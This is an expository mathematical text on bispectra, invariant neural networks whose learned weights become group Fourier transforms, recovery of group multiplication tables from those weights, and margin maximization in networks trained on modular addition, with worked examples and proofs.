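For Z_3, the bispectrum can be inverted by hand. The signal (1, 2, 0) has f̂(0) = 3 and B(1, 1) = 5.20i. Because f̂(2) is the conjugate of f̂(1), B(1, 1) is the cube of f̂(1), so f̂(1) is one of three cube roots, with size √3 and angles of 30, 150 and 270 degrees. For these roots, the inverse transform gives (2, 0, 1), (0, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 0), the three cyclic shifts of the signal.

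The recursion divides by Fourier coefficients, so the theorem requires them to be nonzero. Almost every signal satisfies this condition, but some very simple ones do not. The wave cos(2πg/8) on Z_8 has nonzero coefficients only at frequencies 1 and 7. No entry of its bispectrum has three nonzero factors, so the bispectrum is zero. The same is true of 5cos(2πg/8), so the bispectrum cannot distinguish the two waves. The theorem also does not cover the signals x and y, whose coefficients at frequency 4 are zero, although the bispectrum still separates them.

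Kakarala also states a weaker condition, which allows some coefficients to be zero if the irreps with invertible coefficients include the trivial one and are closed under conjugation and tensor products. For example, a signal on Z_8 that repeats every four places qualifies if all its even-frequency coefficients are nonzero.

### A network with the form of a bispectrum

The Fourier transform is a linear map, so a matrix W with one irrep in each row can compute it. Sanborn and colleagues kept the form of the bispectrum but let training choose W. Their network has the outputs

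β_jk(x) = (W_j x) · (W_k x) · ((W_j ⊙ W_k)† x),

where W_j is the j-th row of W, ⊙ multiplies two rows entry by entry, and † conjugates the result. The third factor uses a property of commutative groups: the entrywise product of two irreps is again an irrep, the one at the sum of their frequencies. If the rows of W are irreps, this factor is the conjugated coefficient that the bispectrum requires, and nobody has to tell the network which row is the sum of which other two. For images of 16 × 16 pixels, W has 256 × 256 complex entries, and these are the only parameters.

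The outputs are cubic in the input and can become very large or very small, so the network divides the output vector by its length. This removes the signal's scale, because multiplying a signal by a positive number c multiplies its bispectrum by c³. Sanborn and colleagues prove that, for signals that meet the usual condition, the normalized bispectrum is still complete up to a scale factor.

The training labels record which inputs lie on the same orbit, but not which transformation connects them. For each input x_a, the loss is

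Σ ‖β̄(x_a) − β̄(x_b)‖² + γ ‖x_a − W†W x_a‖²,

where β̄ is the normalized output and the sum runs over inputs x_b on the same orbit. The first term pulls transformed copies of a signal to the same output. By itself it would also accept a network that gives every input the same output. The second term, the regularizer, prevents this by requiring that W† reconstruct the input from the first layer, and after each update the training procedure rescales every row of W to length 1. Together they push W towards a unitary matrix. Although Sanborn and colleagues call it the orbit separation loss, no term pushes different orbits apart. Separation has to come from the cubic form and from a first layer that loses nothing. The group's Fourier matrix, scaled to be unitary, makes both terms zero.

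The two training datasets came from 100 random 16 × 16 pixel patches of natural photographs. One contained all 256 cyclic shifts of every patch. The other contained, for each patch, copies rotated by a random 30% of the 360 whole-degree angles.

On the shifted patches, the rows of W converged to two-dimensional waves, the irreps of Z_16 × Z_16. On the rotated patches, they came to resemble disk harmonics, which are waves around the circle multiplied by a profile along the radius. As handwritten digits absent from training were gradually shifted or rotated, the first-layer values oscillated as sine waves and the final outputs stayed constant. The rotation result goes beyond the theory that inspired it, because rotations cannot move a pixel to a different distance from the centre, and disk harmonics as wholes are not irreps. The outputs are still invariant because invariance depends only on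 the number of waves around the circle, and the entrywise product adds these numbers correctly whatever the radial profiles are.

Sanborn and colleagues then used the rotation network as a fixed first stage for classifying rotated digits. They reduced its output to 500 dimensions and trained a small conventional network on the result. This classifier reached 98.1% accuracy, compared with 54.7% for a linear baseline and roughly 97% for an earlier model that also learned its group from data. Three models with all or part of the symmetry built in scored between 98.3% and 99.3%.

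To test completeness, the researchers started from random noise and adjusted the pixels of an image until the network's output matched its output for a target digit. With the bispectral network, every run produced a rotated copy of the target. With the two most accurate competitors, the result was often noise or an unrelated image. The comparison somewhat favors the bispectral network, because the researchers read its output before any training on labels. They read the competitors' outputs just before the final classification, where training on digit labels encourages a network to discard handwriting style.

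Sanborn and colleagues also recovered the multiplication tables of small commutative groups from the trained weights. They suggested that the bispectrum's uniqueness as a third-order invariant probably guarantees the Fourier solution. A year later, Marchetti and colleagues proved in *Harmonics of Learning* that, under certain conditions, an invariant network must have such weights.

### Fewer coefficients

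The bispectrum of a signal on a finite group has |G|² matrix entries in total, far more than the signal's |G| values. The triple correlation also has |G|² values, each of which requires a sum over the group. Many of the bispectrum's entries are redundant. The recovery on Z_n used only n of them: B(0, 0), B(0, 1) and B(1, 1) to B(1, n − 2).

*The Selective G-Bispectrum and its Inversion* (Mataigne, Mathe and colleagues, 2024) extends this reduction to non-commutative groups. The algorithm starts with the trivial irrep and one other, and records which irreps appear in the tensor product of the second with itself. It then keeps adding pairs of irreps already reached whose tensor product contains a new one, until no such pair remains. It keeps only the bispectrum matrices of the chosen pairs. For S_3, a good starting choice is the standard irrep, whose tensor square contains all three irreps,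 so three matrices with 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 entries replace nine matrices with 36. Starting with the sign irrep would never reach the standard irrep, because the sign irrep's tensor square contains only the trivial irrep.

For the full octahedral group, the 48 rotations and reflections of a cube, the selection keeps 6 of 100 matrices. Mataigne and colleagues prove that the number of selected coefficients never exceeds |G|, but for a non-commutative group each coefficient is a matrix, so the total number of entries can be several times |G|. The algorithm runs on any finite group, but they prove completeness only for finite commutative groups, the dihedral groups (the symmetries of regular polygons, including S_3), and the octahedral group with and without reflections. These proofs again require signals with no singular Fourier coefficients.

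The selective bispectrum can replace max pooling, the usual invariant layer, which keeps only the largest response over the group. In tests on handwritten characters, it was more accurate than max pooling and faster than the triple correlation. Its accuracy advantage was greatest in networks with few filters and shrank as the number of filters grew.

Lantow and Miolane (2025), in *Selective Disk Bispectrum*, treat images under rotation. They expand an image in disk harmonics, with coefficients a_(n,k), where n counts the waves around the circle and k indexes the radial profile. A rotation by the angle φ multiplies a_(n,k) by e^(inφ). Their selection contains two kinds of products:

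a_(0,1)² a_(0,k)† and a_(1,1) a_(n,1) a_(n+1,k)†.

The first kind yields all coefficients with n = 0. The second yields the magnitude of a_(1,1) and then the remaining coefficients, one value of n at a time, by dividing by coefficients already known. We can set the phase of a_(1,1) to zero, because rotating the image can give it any phase. This proves completeness up to the image's resolution limit, provided a_(n,1) is nonzero for every n below the maximum.

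*bispectrum* (Mathe, Mataigne and colleagues, 2026) collects these constructions in a software library for seven combinations of a group and a domain. The table lists some of its cases, with the disk counts from Lantow and Miolane. "Proved" means proved for signals whose coefficients meet the relevant condition.

| Group and domain | Selective | Full | Completeness of the selective version |
|---|---|---|---|
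| Shifts on Z_128 | 128 | 8,256 | proved |
| Shifts on Z_32 × Z_32 | 1,024 | 524,800 | proved |
| 24 rotations of a cube | 172 | 576 | proved |
| Rotations of a 28 × 28 image on the disk | 97 | 152,025 | proved |
| Rotations of the sphere, up to degree 16 | 426 | 1,341 | conjectured |

On a data-centre GPU, the selective version for Z_128 took 0.14 milliseconds to process a batch of 16 signals, compared with 8.81 milliseconds for the full version. As a pooling layer, the selective bispectrum matched the accuracy of the alternatives on images of tissue samples and beat max pooling by 5 percentage points on three-dimensional scans of organs.

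### The sphere

A signal on the sphere has a vector of 2ℓ + 1 coefficients for each degree ℓ, whereas a function on the rotation group has a (2ℓ + 1) × (2ℓ + 1) matrix. When the signal is written as a function on the group, each coefficient matrix has a single nonzero row, so it is singular for every ℓ above 0. Mathe and colleagues point out that the completeness theorem for invertible coefficients therefore does not directly apply.

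Kakarala gives a separate theorem for domains on which the group can carry any point to any other, and says it covers the sphere. The theorem requires only that each coefficient have the largest rank the domain allows. As worded, it applies to functions with r(hg) = r(g) for every h in a subgroup, and determines them up to a change from r(g) to r(xg). But rotating the sphere changes r(g) to r(gR), with the rotation on the other side, and this generally changes the triple correlation. So the theorem as worded does not show that two spherical signals with the same rotation-invariant bispectrum are rotations of each other.

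The selective version of Mathe and colleagues also lacks a completeness proof. A signal up to degree L is described by (L + 1)² real numbers, and rotations account for three of them, so a smooth complete invariant needs on the order of L² values. The full spherical bispectrum has on the order of L³, while the selective version has on the order of L², consisting of selected bispectrum entries and some squared lengths of tensor-product components. Mathe and colleagues build it one degree at a time, so that once the lower degrees are known, the new bispectrum entries are linear in the unknown coefficients. The derivatives at each degree have full rank, so any small change to the coefficients at that degree changes the invariant, but two quite different signals could still have the same invariant. In tests up to degree 15, a solver working degree by degree recovered every signal, and Mathe and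 colleagues conjecture that almost all signals can be recovered.

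## Invariance: a theorem that the weights must be the group's Fourier transform

Sanborn and colleagues obtained waves by training for invariance, and suspected that the form of the bispectrum guaranteed them. In *Harmonics of Learning*, Marchetti and colleagues, including Sanborn, proved without using the bispectrum that exact invariance is enough. The proof holds for any finite group and any network with an algebraic property they call unitary symmetries.

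### The setting and two definitions

The input is a signal x, with one complex number x(g) for each element g of a finite group G. The network's first step is linear and consists of k units. Unit i has a d_i × d_i matrix of complex weights W_i(g) for every element g, and computes

W_i(x) = Σ W_i(g) x(g), with the sum over all g in G.

If d_i = 1, this is an ordinary neuron with |G| complex weights. A unit with d_i > 1 outputs a matrix instead of a number, and researchers sometimes call it a capsule. The network may then apply further operations. We write φ(W) for the function the network computes with weights W, and φ(W, x) for its output on the signal x.

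The group translates signals and weights in the same way: (g·x)(a) = x(g⁻¹a) and (g·W)(a) = W(g⁻¹a). A network has the adjunction property if

φ(W, g·x) = φ(g⁻¹·W, x) for every g and x,

so that translating the input has the same effect as translating the weights the other way. A network that uses x only through the sums W_i(x) always has this property, because Σ W(a) x(g⁻¹a) becomes Σ W(gb) x(b) when we write a = gb. The property turns a fact about inputs into a fact about weights. If no translation of the input changes the output, then φ(g·W) and φ(W) are the same function for every g.

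The second definition concerns how much of the weights we can infer from the function. A network has unitary symmetries if any two weight settings W and W' that compute the same function, and have ‖W_i‖ = ‖W'_i‖ for every unit, are related by

W_i(a) = W'_i(a) U_i for every a in G,

where U_i is a unitary matrix that depends on the unit but not on a. For an ordinary neuron, U_i is a single complex number of absolute value 1. Once we know the length of its weight vector, the function therefore fixes the neuron's weights up to one common phase.

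### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem (Theorem 10 in the paper) has three hypotheses:

- The network has unitary symmetries.
- φ(g·W) = φ(W) for every g in G.
- For each unit i, the |G| matrices W_i(g) span the space of all d_i × d_i matrices. In other words, W_i is surjective as a linear map.

Then for each unit there are a fixed matrix M_i and a unitary irrep ρ_i of dimension d_i such that

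W_i(g) = M_i ρ_i(g)† for every g in G.

Apart from M_i, this is the formula for one coefficient of the group Fourier transform. The third hypothesis is mild for an ordinary neuron, which satisfies it if any weight is nonzero. For larger units it implies d_i² ≤ |G|.

The proof treats each unit separately, so we can drop the index i. Fix an element g. Translation by g only reorders the weight matrices, which leaves the norm unchanged, and by hypothesis it also leaves the function unchanged. Unitary symmetries therefore supply a unitary matrix, call it ρ(g), with

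W(g⁻¹a) = W(a) ρ(g) for every a.

Invariance has now produced one unitary matrix for each group element, but nothing yet connects these matrices to one another. To connect them, translate by gh in two ways. Applying the formula once to gh gives W((gh)⁻¹a) = W(a) ρ(gh). Since (gh)⁻¹a = h⁻¹(g⁻¹a), applying it first for h and then for g gives

W(h⁻¹g⁻¹a) = W(g⁻¹a) ρ(h) = W(a) ρ(g) ρ(h).

Hence W(a) [ρ(gh) − ρ(g)ρ(h)] = 0 for every a. Because the matrices W(a) span all d × d matrices, some linear combination of them is the identity. Taking the same combination of these equations gives ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h), so ρ is a representation. Setting a = e in the first formula gives W(g⁻¹) = W(e) ρ(g), or equivalently W(g) = W(e) ρ(g)†, so the fixed matrix M is W(e).

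It remains to show that ρ is irreducible. Suppose there is a subspace S, neither zero nor the whole space, that every ρ(g) maps to itself. Then every W(g) = M ρ(g)† maps S into M S, and so does every linear combination of the W(g). The subspace M S has at most the dimension of S, so it is not the whole space, and some d × d matrices map S outside it. The W(g) therefore cannot span all d × d matrices, which contradicts the third hypothesis.

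Without that hypothesis, the conclusion can fail. On S_3, let a single 2 × 2 unit have the diagonal weights W(g) = diag(1, sign(g)), and let the network output W(x)W(x)†. The output is invariant because translation multiplies the second diagonal entry of W(x) by 1 or −1, and the product cancels the sign. But the unit contains two irreps, one in each diagonal entry, and its six matrices span only 2 of the 4 dimensions of the space of 2 × 2 matrices.

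The steps of the proof are short because most of the result follows from the definition of unitary symmetries. Whether the theorem explains anything about real networks depends largely on which of them have such symmetries.

### One complex neuron on a cyclic group

For Z_n and a single complex neuron with output |Σ W(a) x(a)|², the argument takes a few lines. If shifting the signal by one place never changes the output, there is a complex number c of absolute value 1 with W(a − 1) = c W(a) for every a. Going once round the ring returns to the starting weight, so cⁿ = 1 and c = e^(2πik/n) for some whole number k. Therefore

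W(a) = W(0) e^(−2πika/n).

The frequency k can be any of 0, 1, …, n − 1. On Z_4 with k = 1, the weights are (1, −i, −1, i). The signal (1, 2, 0, 0) gives 1 − 2i, and its shifted copy (0, 1, 2, 0) gives −2 − i, so both outputs are 5. The weights (1, 1, 0, 0), which are not a wave, give outputs of 9 for the first signal and 1 for the second.

Since k = 0 is allowed, a network in which every neuron has constant weights also satisfies the theorem, although its output depends only on the sum of the signal. The theorem determines the form of each unit's weights, but not which irreps the network uses.

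Suppose also that the whole first layer is unitary up to scale, W†W = |G| I. Marchetti and colleagues show in a corollary that W is then the full Fourier transform, apart from the fixed matrices M_i. If units i and j had the same irrep, the orthogonality relations would force M_i or M_j to be zero. So the units all have different irreps, and because the squares of their dimensions add up to |G|, every irrep appears exactly once. For S_3, the layer must consist of two ordinary neurons and one 2 × 2 unit.

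The paper states that each M_i has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared absolute values of its entries) of 1. This is correct only for one-dimensional irreps. By hypothesis, W preserves length up to the factor √|G|. The Fourier transform does too, so multiplying by M_i must preserve the length of every matrix. M_i is therefore unitary, and its Frobenius norm is √d_i, where d_i is the dimension of the irrep.

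### Which networks qualify

Marchetti and colleagues prove the property for three kinds of network, all with complex weights.

Spectral networks generalize the architecture of Sanborn and colleagues to products of any order and to non-commutative groups. In the simplest kind, of order one, each unit outputs W_i(x)W_i(x)†, which is a power spectrum if the weights are irreps. This output expands to Σ x(g) x̄(h) W(g)W(h)†. If W and W' give the same output for every complex signal, the coefficients must match, so W(g)W(h)† = W'(g)W'(h)† for all g and h. Stacking the |G| matrices of each setting into two tall matrices A and B turns these equations into AA† = BB†. The polar decomposition then gives A = BU for a unitary U, so the network has the unitary symmetries that the definition requires. The theorem does not require the output to be a complete invariant, so the outputs can determine the weights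 up to these symmetries even though they discard the relative phases of the signal's coefficients and are identical for some different signals.

The second kind is a single neuron σ(Σ W(a) x(a)) on a commutative group. The condition is that, near zero, σ takes the value σ(0) only at zero itself. A sigmoid or a leaky ReLU (a function that rises steeply for positive numbers and gently for negative ones) meets this condition when applied to the absolute value. If W and W' give the same function, the condition implies that they map the same signals to zero. W and W' are therefore multiples of each other, and the factor has absolute value 1 because their lengths are equal. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The activation max(0, |z| − 1) violates it because all small inputs give zero, but large inputs still determine W up to phase.

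The third kind is a deep network on a commutative group, written as χ(|W_1(x)|², …, |W_k(x)|²), where χ stands for all the layers after the first. The first layer's weight vectors must be orthonormal, which limits their number to |G|, and for small inputs χ must have the form a_1z_1 + … + a_kz_k + b, with nonzero, distinct coefficients a_i. Networks with piecewise linear activations have this affine form within suitable regions. Near zero, the output is then a quadratic function of x, and the weight vectors W_i are eigenvectors of its matrix, with eigenvalues a_i. Because the a_i are distinct, the matrix determines each W_i up to a phase.

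Marchetti and colleagues note that almost every choice of coefficients meets the second condition, but an important class of invariant networks does not. Suppose the first layer is the identity matrix, so that each neuron receives one entry of the signal, and the rest of the network sums the squares. All the coefficients a_i then equal 1. The output Σ|x(a)|² is invariant under every translation and the first layer is orthonormal, but the weights contain no waves. Convolutional networks with sum pooling get their invariance in much the same way, by applying one filter at every position and weighting all positions equally. The genericity argument covers coefficients picked at random, so it does not apply when a designer or a training procedure has made them equal.

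### Recovering the group from the weights

If the first layer is the Fourier transform, anyone who has the weights can work out the group's multiplication table without knowing the group. Collect the weights for element g from all units into one list W(g), and assume that W_i(e) = I for every unit, which removes the matrices M_i. Then W(g) is the list of the matrices ρ_i(g)†, and multiplying two lists irrep by irrep gives W(h)W(g) = W(gh). To find gh, compute this product and look for the element l whose list W(l) is closest. (Marchetti and colleagues write the two factors in the opposite order. For a non-commutative group this gives the transposed table, which is the table of the same group after replacing each element's name by that of its inverse.)

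On Z_3, with ω = e^(2πi/3), the lists are W(0) = (1, 1, 1), W(1) = (1, ω², ω) and W(2) = (1, ω, ω²). The product of the last two is (1, 1, 1), which is W(0), so 1 + 2 = 0. With exact weights, the distance from the product to any list is either 0 or √(2|G|), about 2.45 here, so only one list matches. This separation requires all the irreps. With the sign irrep alone, the three rotations in S_3 would have identical weights.

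Trained weights are never exact, but a multiplication table is discrete, so small errors should not alter it. Theorem 17 in the paper makes this precise with two measures of error. L is the largest absolute value of an entry in W†W − |G|I, and measures how far the first layer is from unitary. The unitarity defect ω_φ(δ) measures how far two weight settings of equal norm can be from a unitary change of each other when their functions differ by at most δ. Recovery is correct if W_i(e) = I for every unit, L ≤ |G|/2, and, for every g,

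ω_φ(δ_g) < √(1/2 − L/|G|) / (√(|G| + L) + 1),

where δ_g is the distance between the functions φ(g·W) and φ(W).

The right-hand side comes from comparing two distances. The squared length of each list W(g) is at least |G| − L, and the inner product of two different lists is at most L in absolute value. Two lists are therefore at least √(2|G| − 4L) apart. Let ε be the right-hand side of the bound. By hypothesis there is a unitary matrix ρ_i(g) such that replacing W_i(gh) by W_i(h)ρ_i(g) causes an error below ε. Taking h = e, the error from replacing W_i(g) by ρ_i(g) is also below ε. Multiplying by W_i(h), whose length is at most √(|G| + L), and adding the two errors gives

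‖W_i(h)W_i(g) − W_i(gh)‖ < (√(|G| + L) + 1) ε = √(1/2 − L/|G|).

There are at most |G| units, so the whole product W(h)W(g) lies within √|G| · √(1/2 − L/|G|) of W(gh). This bound is half the smallest distance between two lists, so the list nearest the product is W(gh).

The guarantee becomes strict quickly as groups grow. With a perfectly unitary first layer (L = 0) and six elements, a neuron's weight vector may be off by 0.205 when its length is 2.45, an error of about 8%. For 113 elements, the permitted error is about 0.6%. Marchetti and colleagues also give an explicit bound on the unitarity defect of a single neuron. For the squared absolute value and weights of length 1, it is

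ω_φ(δ) ≤ √(2(1 − √(1 − δ))),

where δ is the largest difference in output over signals of length 1. An error of 8% in the weights then corresponds to a change in output, under translation, of only about 0.7% of the neuron's maximum.

### Experiments with three small groups

Sanborn and colleagues had already used this recovery procedure on commutative groups, and claimed to be the first to learn a group's multiplication table from data alone. Marchetti and colleagues tested it on C_6 (the cyclic group Z_6), on C_2 × C_2 × C_2 (triples of bits, added without carrying), and on the non-commutative group D_3, which is isomorphic to S_3.

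They trained spectral networks of order one with a contrastive method, which uses pairs of related inputs rather than labels. They drew a signal x at random from a Gaussian distribution, picked a group element g at random, and gave the network the pair x and g·x without revealing g. The loss was

Σ ‖φ(W, x) − φ(W, g·x)‖² + η ‖ |G| I − WW† ‖²,

with the first sum over all pairs and units. As in the loss of Sanborn and colleagues, the first term rewards invariance and the second keeps the layer close to unitary. After training, the researchers extracted a multiplication table and compared it with the true one under every possible relabelling of the elements, 720 for six elements and 40,320 for eight. The tables were correct for all three groups.

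In a second experiment, they added Gaussian noise to the second signal in each pair and trained 20 networks at each noise level. Recovery succeeded in most runs up to a standard deviation of about 0.5, half that of the signal values. Beyond a critical level it failed, with accuracy dropping from 1 to 0 over a narrow range.

Marchetti and colleagues say this robustness is consistent with their error bound. The connection is loose, because the bound limits the trained network's deviation from invariance, whereas the experiment varied the noise in the training data. Noise that is independent from pair to pair largely averages out during training, so a network can receive very noisy data and still end up almost exactly invariant. The experiment shows that the method is practical for groups of six or eight elements but does not measure how sharp the bound is.

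The architecture also requires some prior knowledge of the group, because the sizes of the units must match the dimensions of the irreps. This means six units of size 1 for C_6, and units of sizes 1, 1 and 2 for D_3. The squares of the irrep dimensions must sum to the order of the group, and these are the only two options for order six, so for such a small group one could try both. By the corollary, the wrong choice leaves no weights that make both terms of the loss zero.

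### Why one real neuron is not enough

The networks in the group composition experiments have real weights, and invariance restricts a real neuron more than a complex one. For real weights u and output (u·x)², where u·x is the sum of u(a)x(a), the only available unitary matrices are the numbers 1 and −1. Invariance on Z_n therefore requires that shifting u by one place gives u or −u. This excludes every frequency except those where the weights are constant or, if n is even, alternate in sign.

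A cosine neuron shows the problem. Let u(a) = cos(2πa/8) on Z_8. A signal with a single 1 at position 0 gives the output 1, and the same signal moved to position 2 gives cos²(90°) = 0. The complex neuron with weights e^(−2πia/8) gives 1 in both cases, because

|Σ e^(−2πia/8) x(a)|² = (Σ cos(2πa/8) x(a))² + (Σ sin(2πa/8) x(a))²

for any real signal x. One complex neuron thus does the work of two real neurons with the same frequency, equal amplitudes and phases a quarter-turn apart, whose squares a later layer adds up. Larger groups of neurons work too. If m ≥ 2 cosine neurons of one frequency have phases spaced evenly over half a turn, the sum of their squared outputs is invariant. In a real network, invariance is a property of such groups, so a theorem that treats each real neuron separately cannot capture it.

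*Harmonics of Learning* leaves a full theory over the real numbers to future work, but its lemma on AA† = BB† also holds for real matrices, with a real orthogonal matrix in place of U. So if (u·x)² + (v·x)² is invariant under all shifts, each shift must rotate or reflect the pair (u, v). For odd n, this means that u and v are either both constant or waves of the same frequency, a quarter-turn apart. Networks trained on modular addition show a similar pattern. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a study of how two-layer networks learn features one after another, the neurons form groups that share a frequency and differ in phase.

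### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem's most serious limitation is that it assumes invariance. It describes the weights of a network that is already invariant, and does not show that training would produce one. In the experiments, the loss directly rewarded invariance and pushed the layer towards a unitary matrix, which are the two hypotheses of the corollary. This supports the claim that both can be met together in practice, but a network trained on another objective might meet neither. A later paper, *Alternating Gradient Flows*, still describes the lack of a precise theoretical explanation for why Fourier features emerge as an open problem. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti and colleagues say that the theorem explains the features by the symmetry of the task, and they set out to derive them from training instead.

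Group composition also fits the hypotheses poorly. The task has a symmetry of the right kind, since replacing the pair (a, b) by (ah⁻¹, hb) leaves the product ab unchanged. But the theorem requires identical outputs for the two pairs, and a network can answer both correctly with quite different scores. The theorem also requires this invariance for every complex signal, whereas a composition network is trained on at most |G|² pairs of one-hot vectors.

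Marchetti and colleagues extend the theory to signals that are not defined on the group itself, such as images. The extension covers any finite set of positions where every group element except the identity moves every position, as quarter-turns do for an image with an even number of pixels per side. The positions then split into separate copies of the group, and the proof shows that a complex neuron's weights follow the same irrep on each copy, with a free factor for each. This agrees with the disk harmonics that Sanborn and colleagues found, whose wave around the circle is fixed but whose radial profile is not.

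The theorem does not cover localized waves, which fade out away from a centre, although the paper's introduction gives them as the most common example of features that recur across learning systems. Gabor filters, which are localized waves, appear in the first layers of image models and in the visual cortex of cats, monkeys and mice. A localized wave responds to only one part of an image, so its response changes when the image moves, and its weights are not a representation of the translation group. Marchetti and colleagues suspect that groupoids, algebraic structures in which only some pairs of elements can be multiplied, could extend the theory to such filters. They also leave open whether attention, the operation in transformers that mixes information between input positions, has unitary symmetries, so the theorem is not known to apply to the transformer in which Nanda and colleagues found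 sine waves.

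## Margin maximization and modular addition

Many settings of the weights give the correct answer to every modular addition question, and some of them contain no waves. Morwani and colleagues single out the wave solutions by their margin, which is the smallest gap, across all inputs, between the correct answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer.

### From the loss to the margin

Let θ be the weights of a network and h(θ) its margin. In the quadratic network, every score is a sum of products of three weights, so multiplying θ by c > 0 multiplies every score, and therefore the margin, by c³. A network whose outputs scale by a fixed power of c in this way is called homogeneous. Because scaling the weights can make a positive margin arbitrarily large, we compare margins at a fixed norm. The normalized margin is h(θ/‖θ‖), and γ* is its largest possible value.

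In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) add a penalty λ‖θ‖^r to the cross-entropy loss, for any norm and any exponent r > 0. They prove that if γ* is positive, the normalized margin of the global minimizer approaches γ* as λ goes to zero. They state the theorem for two classes and extend it to any number.

This is because a network with large weights and no wrong answers has a loss of roughly exp(−γ‖θ‖³), where γ is its normalized margin. To bring the loss down to ε, the network needs ‖θ‖³ ≈ ln(1/ε)/γ. Weights with twice the normalized margin reach the same loss at a norm 1.26 times smaller, so they have a smaller penalty. The approximation holds only for large norms, because at small norms the inputs with larger leads also contribute noticeably to the loss. As λ shrinks, the best norm grows, and the smallest lead determines which network has the lower sum of loss and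 penalty.

The theorem describes only the global minimizer. Wei and colleagues also prove that a noisy form of gradient descent reaches it for two-layer networks of infinite width, but their proof does not cover quadratic neurons. It assumes that a neuron's output grows with the square of the scale of its weights, and a quadratic neuron's output grows with the cube.

### What gradient flow guarantees

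Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study training without any penalty. They follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on a homogeneous network with an exponential or cross-entropy loss. Their results start from the moment when the loss is so low that every training answer must be correct. From then on the norm of the weights grows without limit. For the exponential loss, Lyu and Li define a smoothed margin,

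ln(1/L) / ‖θ‖^ν,

where L is the training loss and ν is the power in the scaling rule (3 for the quadratic network). With N training points, this differs from the normalized margin by at most ln N/‖θ‖^ν, which goes to zero.

The proof splits the motion of the weights into a radial part, which changes only their length, and a tangential part, which changes their direction. Lyu and Li show that the smoothed margin never falls, and that it rises whenever the direction changes. The margin at fixed norm is bounded, so the smoothed margin cannot rise without limit, and at some moments the direction must hardly move. At those moments the weights nearly satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for minimizing ½‖θ‖² while keeping the lead on every training point at 1 or more. This problem is equivalent to maximizing the normalized margin.

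The KKT conditions require θ to be a non-negative combination of the gradients of the leads that equal 1. Every maximum satisfies them, but other points can too, because the problem is non-convex. Lyu and Li prove that every limiting direction of the weights is a KKT point, and note that it is easy to construct examples in which gradient descent misses the largest margin. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) also states its results in terms of KKT points.

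Modular addition shows why a KKT guarantee cannot replace a proof about the global maximum. Suppose that eight neurons of equal size compute cos(2πζ(a + b − c)/p) for one frequency ζ, and that all other neurons are exactly zero. The gradient for each of the eight is a multiple of its own weights, and the gradient for a neuron at zero is zero. Gradient flow therefore scales up the eight neurons' weights without changing their direction, and the network never learns another frequency. For p = 71 it classifies every input correctly, but its margin at fixed Euclidean norm is about 44 times smaller than if it spread its weights evenly over all 35 frequencies. Random starting weights contain every frequency, so this example does not describe typical training.

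### A certificate for the maximum

Finding the largest margin is a max-min problem: choose θ to maximize the lead on the worst input. Morwani and colleagues solve it by pairing a candidate network θ* with a probability distribution q* over the inputs. The pair must satisfy two conditions:

- q* gives weight only to inputs on which θ* has its smallest lead.
- No weights of norm at most 1 have a larger average lead under q* than θ* has.

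For any θ of norm at most 1, it follows that

h(θ) ≤ average lead of θ under q* ≤ average lead of θ* under q* = h(θ*).

The first inequality holds because the smallest lead cannot exceed an average of the leads, and the remaining steps follow from the two conditions. So θ* has the largest margin, and q* is a certificate of this.

The same q* works for every maximum-margin network θ, and both inequalities in the chain become equalities. So θ must maximize the average lead under q*, and its lead must equal γ* on every input that q* gives positive weight.

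The modular addition table is highly symmetric, so Morwani and colleagues guess that q* is the uniform distribution over all p² input pairs. They then need a network with the same margin on every pair.

With more than two possible answers, we cannot optimize the neurons separately, because a network's highest wrong score is not the sum of its neurons' highest wrong scores. Morwani and colleagues replace the highest wrong score in the margin with a weighted average of the wrong scores and call the result the class-weighted margin. For modular addition, the p − 1 wrong answers have equal weight. An average is never above the maximum, so the class-weighted margin is never below the true one. The two are equal if all the wrong answers with nonzero weight tie for the highest wrong score.

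The class-weighted margin is a sum over neurons, so we can study one neuron at a time. Let β be the largest average contribution that a neuron of norm 1 can make. By the scaling rule, a neuron of norm s contributes at most βs³, so the network's total is at most β times the sum of the cubed norms. That sum is the cube of the L_{2,3} norm, which is why this norm is used. If the L_{2,3} norm is 1, the bound is β, and the network reaches it exactly when every nonzero neuron is a scaled copy of a best neuron. The bound doesn't depend on how the neurons share the total norm, so we can mix best neurons in any proportions until all wrong answers tie. With the plain L_2 norm, we couldn't mix them freely, because a single neuron holding all the weight would give the largest average.

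### The theorem for addition modulo p

Theorem 7 of Morwani and colleagues concerns two-layer quadratic networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, where p is an odd prime, and the dataset of all p² pairs. The largest margin at L_{2,3} norm 1 is

γ* = √(2/27) / (√p (p − 1)).

Every network that reaches it has these properties:

- In each neuron, the vectors u, v and w are cosine waves that share one frequency ζ, between 1 and (p − 1)/2, and one amplitude λ. Entry a of u, for instance, is λ cos(θ_u + 2πζa/p). The phases of the three waves add up, so that θ_u + θ_v = θ_w.
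- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 occurs in at least one neuron.

For p = 71, the theorem applies from 280 neurons upwards and gives a maximum margin of γ* ≈ 0.00046. This value is small because the norm is only 1. Scores grow with the cube of the norm, so at an L_{2,3} norm of about 28 the correct answer leads by 10 on every pair. Adding neurons beyond 280 doesn't raise the maximum margin.

### The best single neuron

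Let η(δ) be a neuron's score for the candidate a + b − δ, averaged over all pairs (a, b). Its class-weighted margin is η(0) minus the average of η(δ) over the p − 1 nonzero values of δ. Adding a constant to w changes nothing, so we can assume that w sums to zero, and then the squared terms u_a² and v_b² drop out. What remains is the three-way product that an earlier section split by irrep. In Fourier coefficients it is

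(2 / ((p − 1)p²)) Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j), with the sum over all j ≠ 0.

The weights are real, so the coefficient at −j is the conjugate of the one at j, and the two terms combine into one:

(4 / ((p − 1)p²)) Σ |û(j)| |v̂(j)| |ŵ(j)| cos(θ_u(j) + θ_v(j) − θ_w(j)), with j from 1 to (p − 1)/2.

Here θ_u(j) is the phase of û(j), and likewise for v and w. The norm limits the sizes of the coefficients but not their phases. The best neuron therefore makes each cosine equal to 1, which gives the rule θ_u + θ_v = θ_w.

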